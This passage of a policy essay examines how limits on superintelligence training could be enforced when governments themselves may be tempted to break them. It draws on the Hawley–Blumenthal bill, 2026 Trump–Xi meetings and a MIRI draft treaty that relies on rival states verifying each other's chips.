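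The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, as posted on congress.wiki, would have the Energy Department propose options for overseeing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". If the government took over the leading developers, the same administration would control both the body enforcing limits on AI training and the body most tempted to break them.

Britain's Chemical Weapons Act offers a partial solution. It binds the government, although nobody can prosecute the government itself. A court can declare that the government acted unlawfully, and individual civil servants face the same criminal liability as anyone else. An AI law could do the same, so that a colonel who ordered an illegal training run would risk prison. The prosecutors would still work for the government, but they might bring the case after an election had replaced the people who approved the run.

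### Trump, Xi and the race

The attitude of the two governments that matter most is not encouraging. In his September 2026 speech to the United Nations about winning the race to superintelligence, President Trump opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and promised to keep the United States ahead, Roll Call reported. Cappelletti noted that his resistance to more oversight had put him at odds with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who had recently called for it. This differs from the usual picture of regulation, in which the government restrains reluctant companies.

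The speech does not prove that Trump would refuse to enforce a training limit. No such limit exists, and he might think differently about a treaty he had negotiated himself. But a developer's lawyers would read the speech when estimating w. A president who believes that whoever gets superintelligence first "wins" would find it hard to shut down the American company in the lead.

Two days later, Xi called for safeguards during a visit to the White House while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two leaders did agree to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to the headline of CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). One government could use the channel to ask the other about a suspicious data centre, although neither would have to answer truthfully.

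Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and always keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The same day, Trump told a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

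Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific promise. He told CNBC the next day that both leaders wanted a human involved in any military decision made with AI and that no major operation should start without one, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

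That understanding concerns the use of AI, so either country could train a model with 10^27 operations and still comply, provided that an officer approved each major attack. It therefore gives neither government anything to enforce against a developer. "Human control" is also too vague for a criminal statute, because each government could decide for itself that its systems were under control.

Some American politicians and campaigners want more than this. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal. The MIRI draft treaty also relies on verification. Scher and colleagues assume that the parties will not trust one another, so they support having the United States and China independently check each other's chips.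 Members could respond to a violation with sanctions and visa bans and, if necessary, disrupt the development of superintelligence.

Relying on rival governments to find violations is more promising than relying on prosecutors, because rivals have a strong motive to look. But the United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs the agreement, so no higher authority could rule against either of them. They might even agree to overlook each other's military programmes while punishing smaller countries. Sanctions that would ruin a small economy also may not change the policy of a superpower that expects to win the AI race.

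Suspicion that a rival is cheating could quickly undermine domestic enforcement. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An American president who received a credible report of a secret Chinese training run would have less time than that to decide whether to keep prosecuting American developers. Alibek stopped believing that the other side was cheating only after he visited its laboratories. Inspectors from the rival country would have to begin regular visits to government data centres well before such a report arrived.
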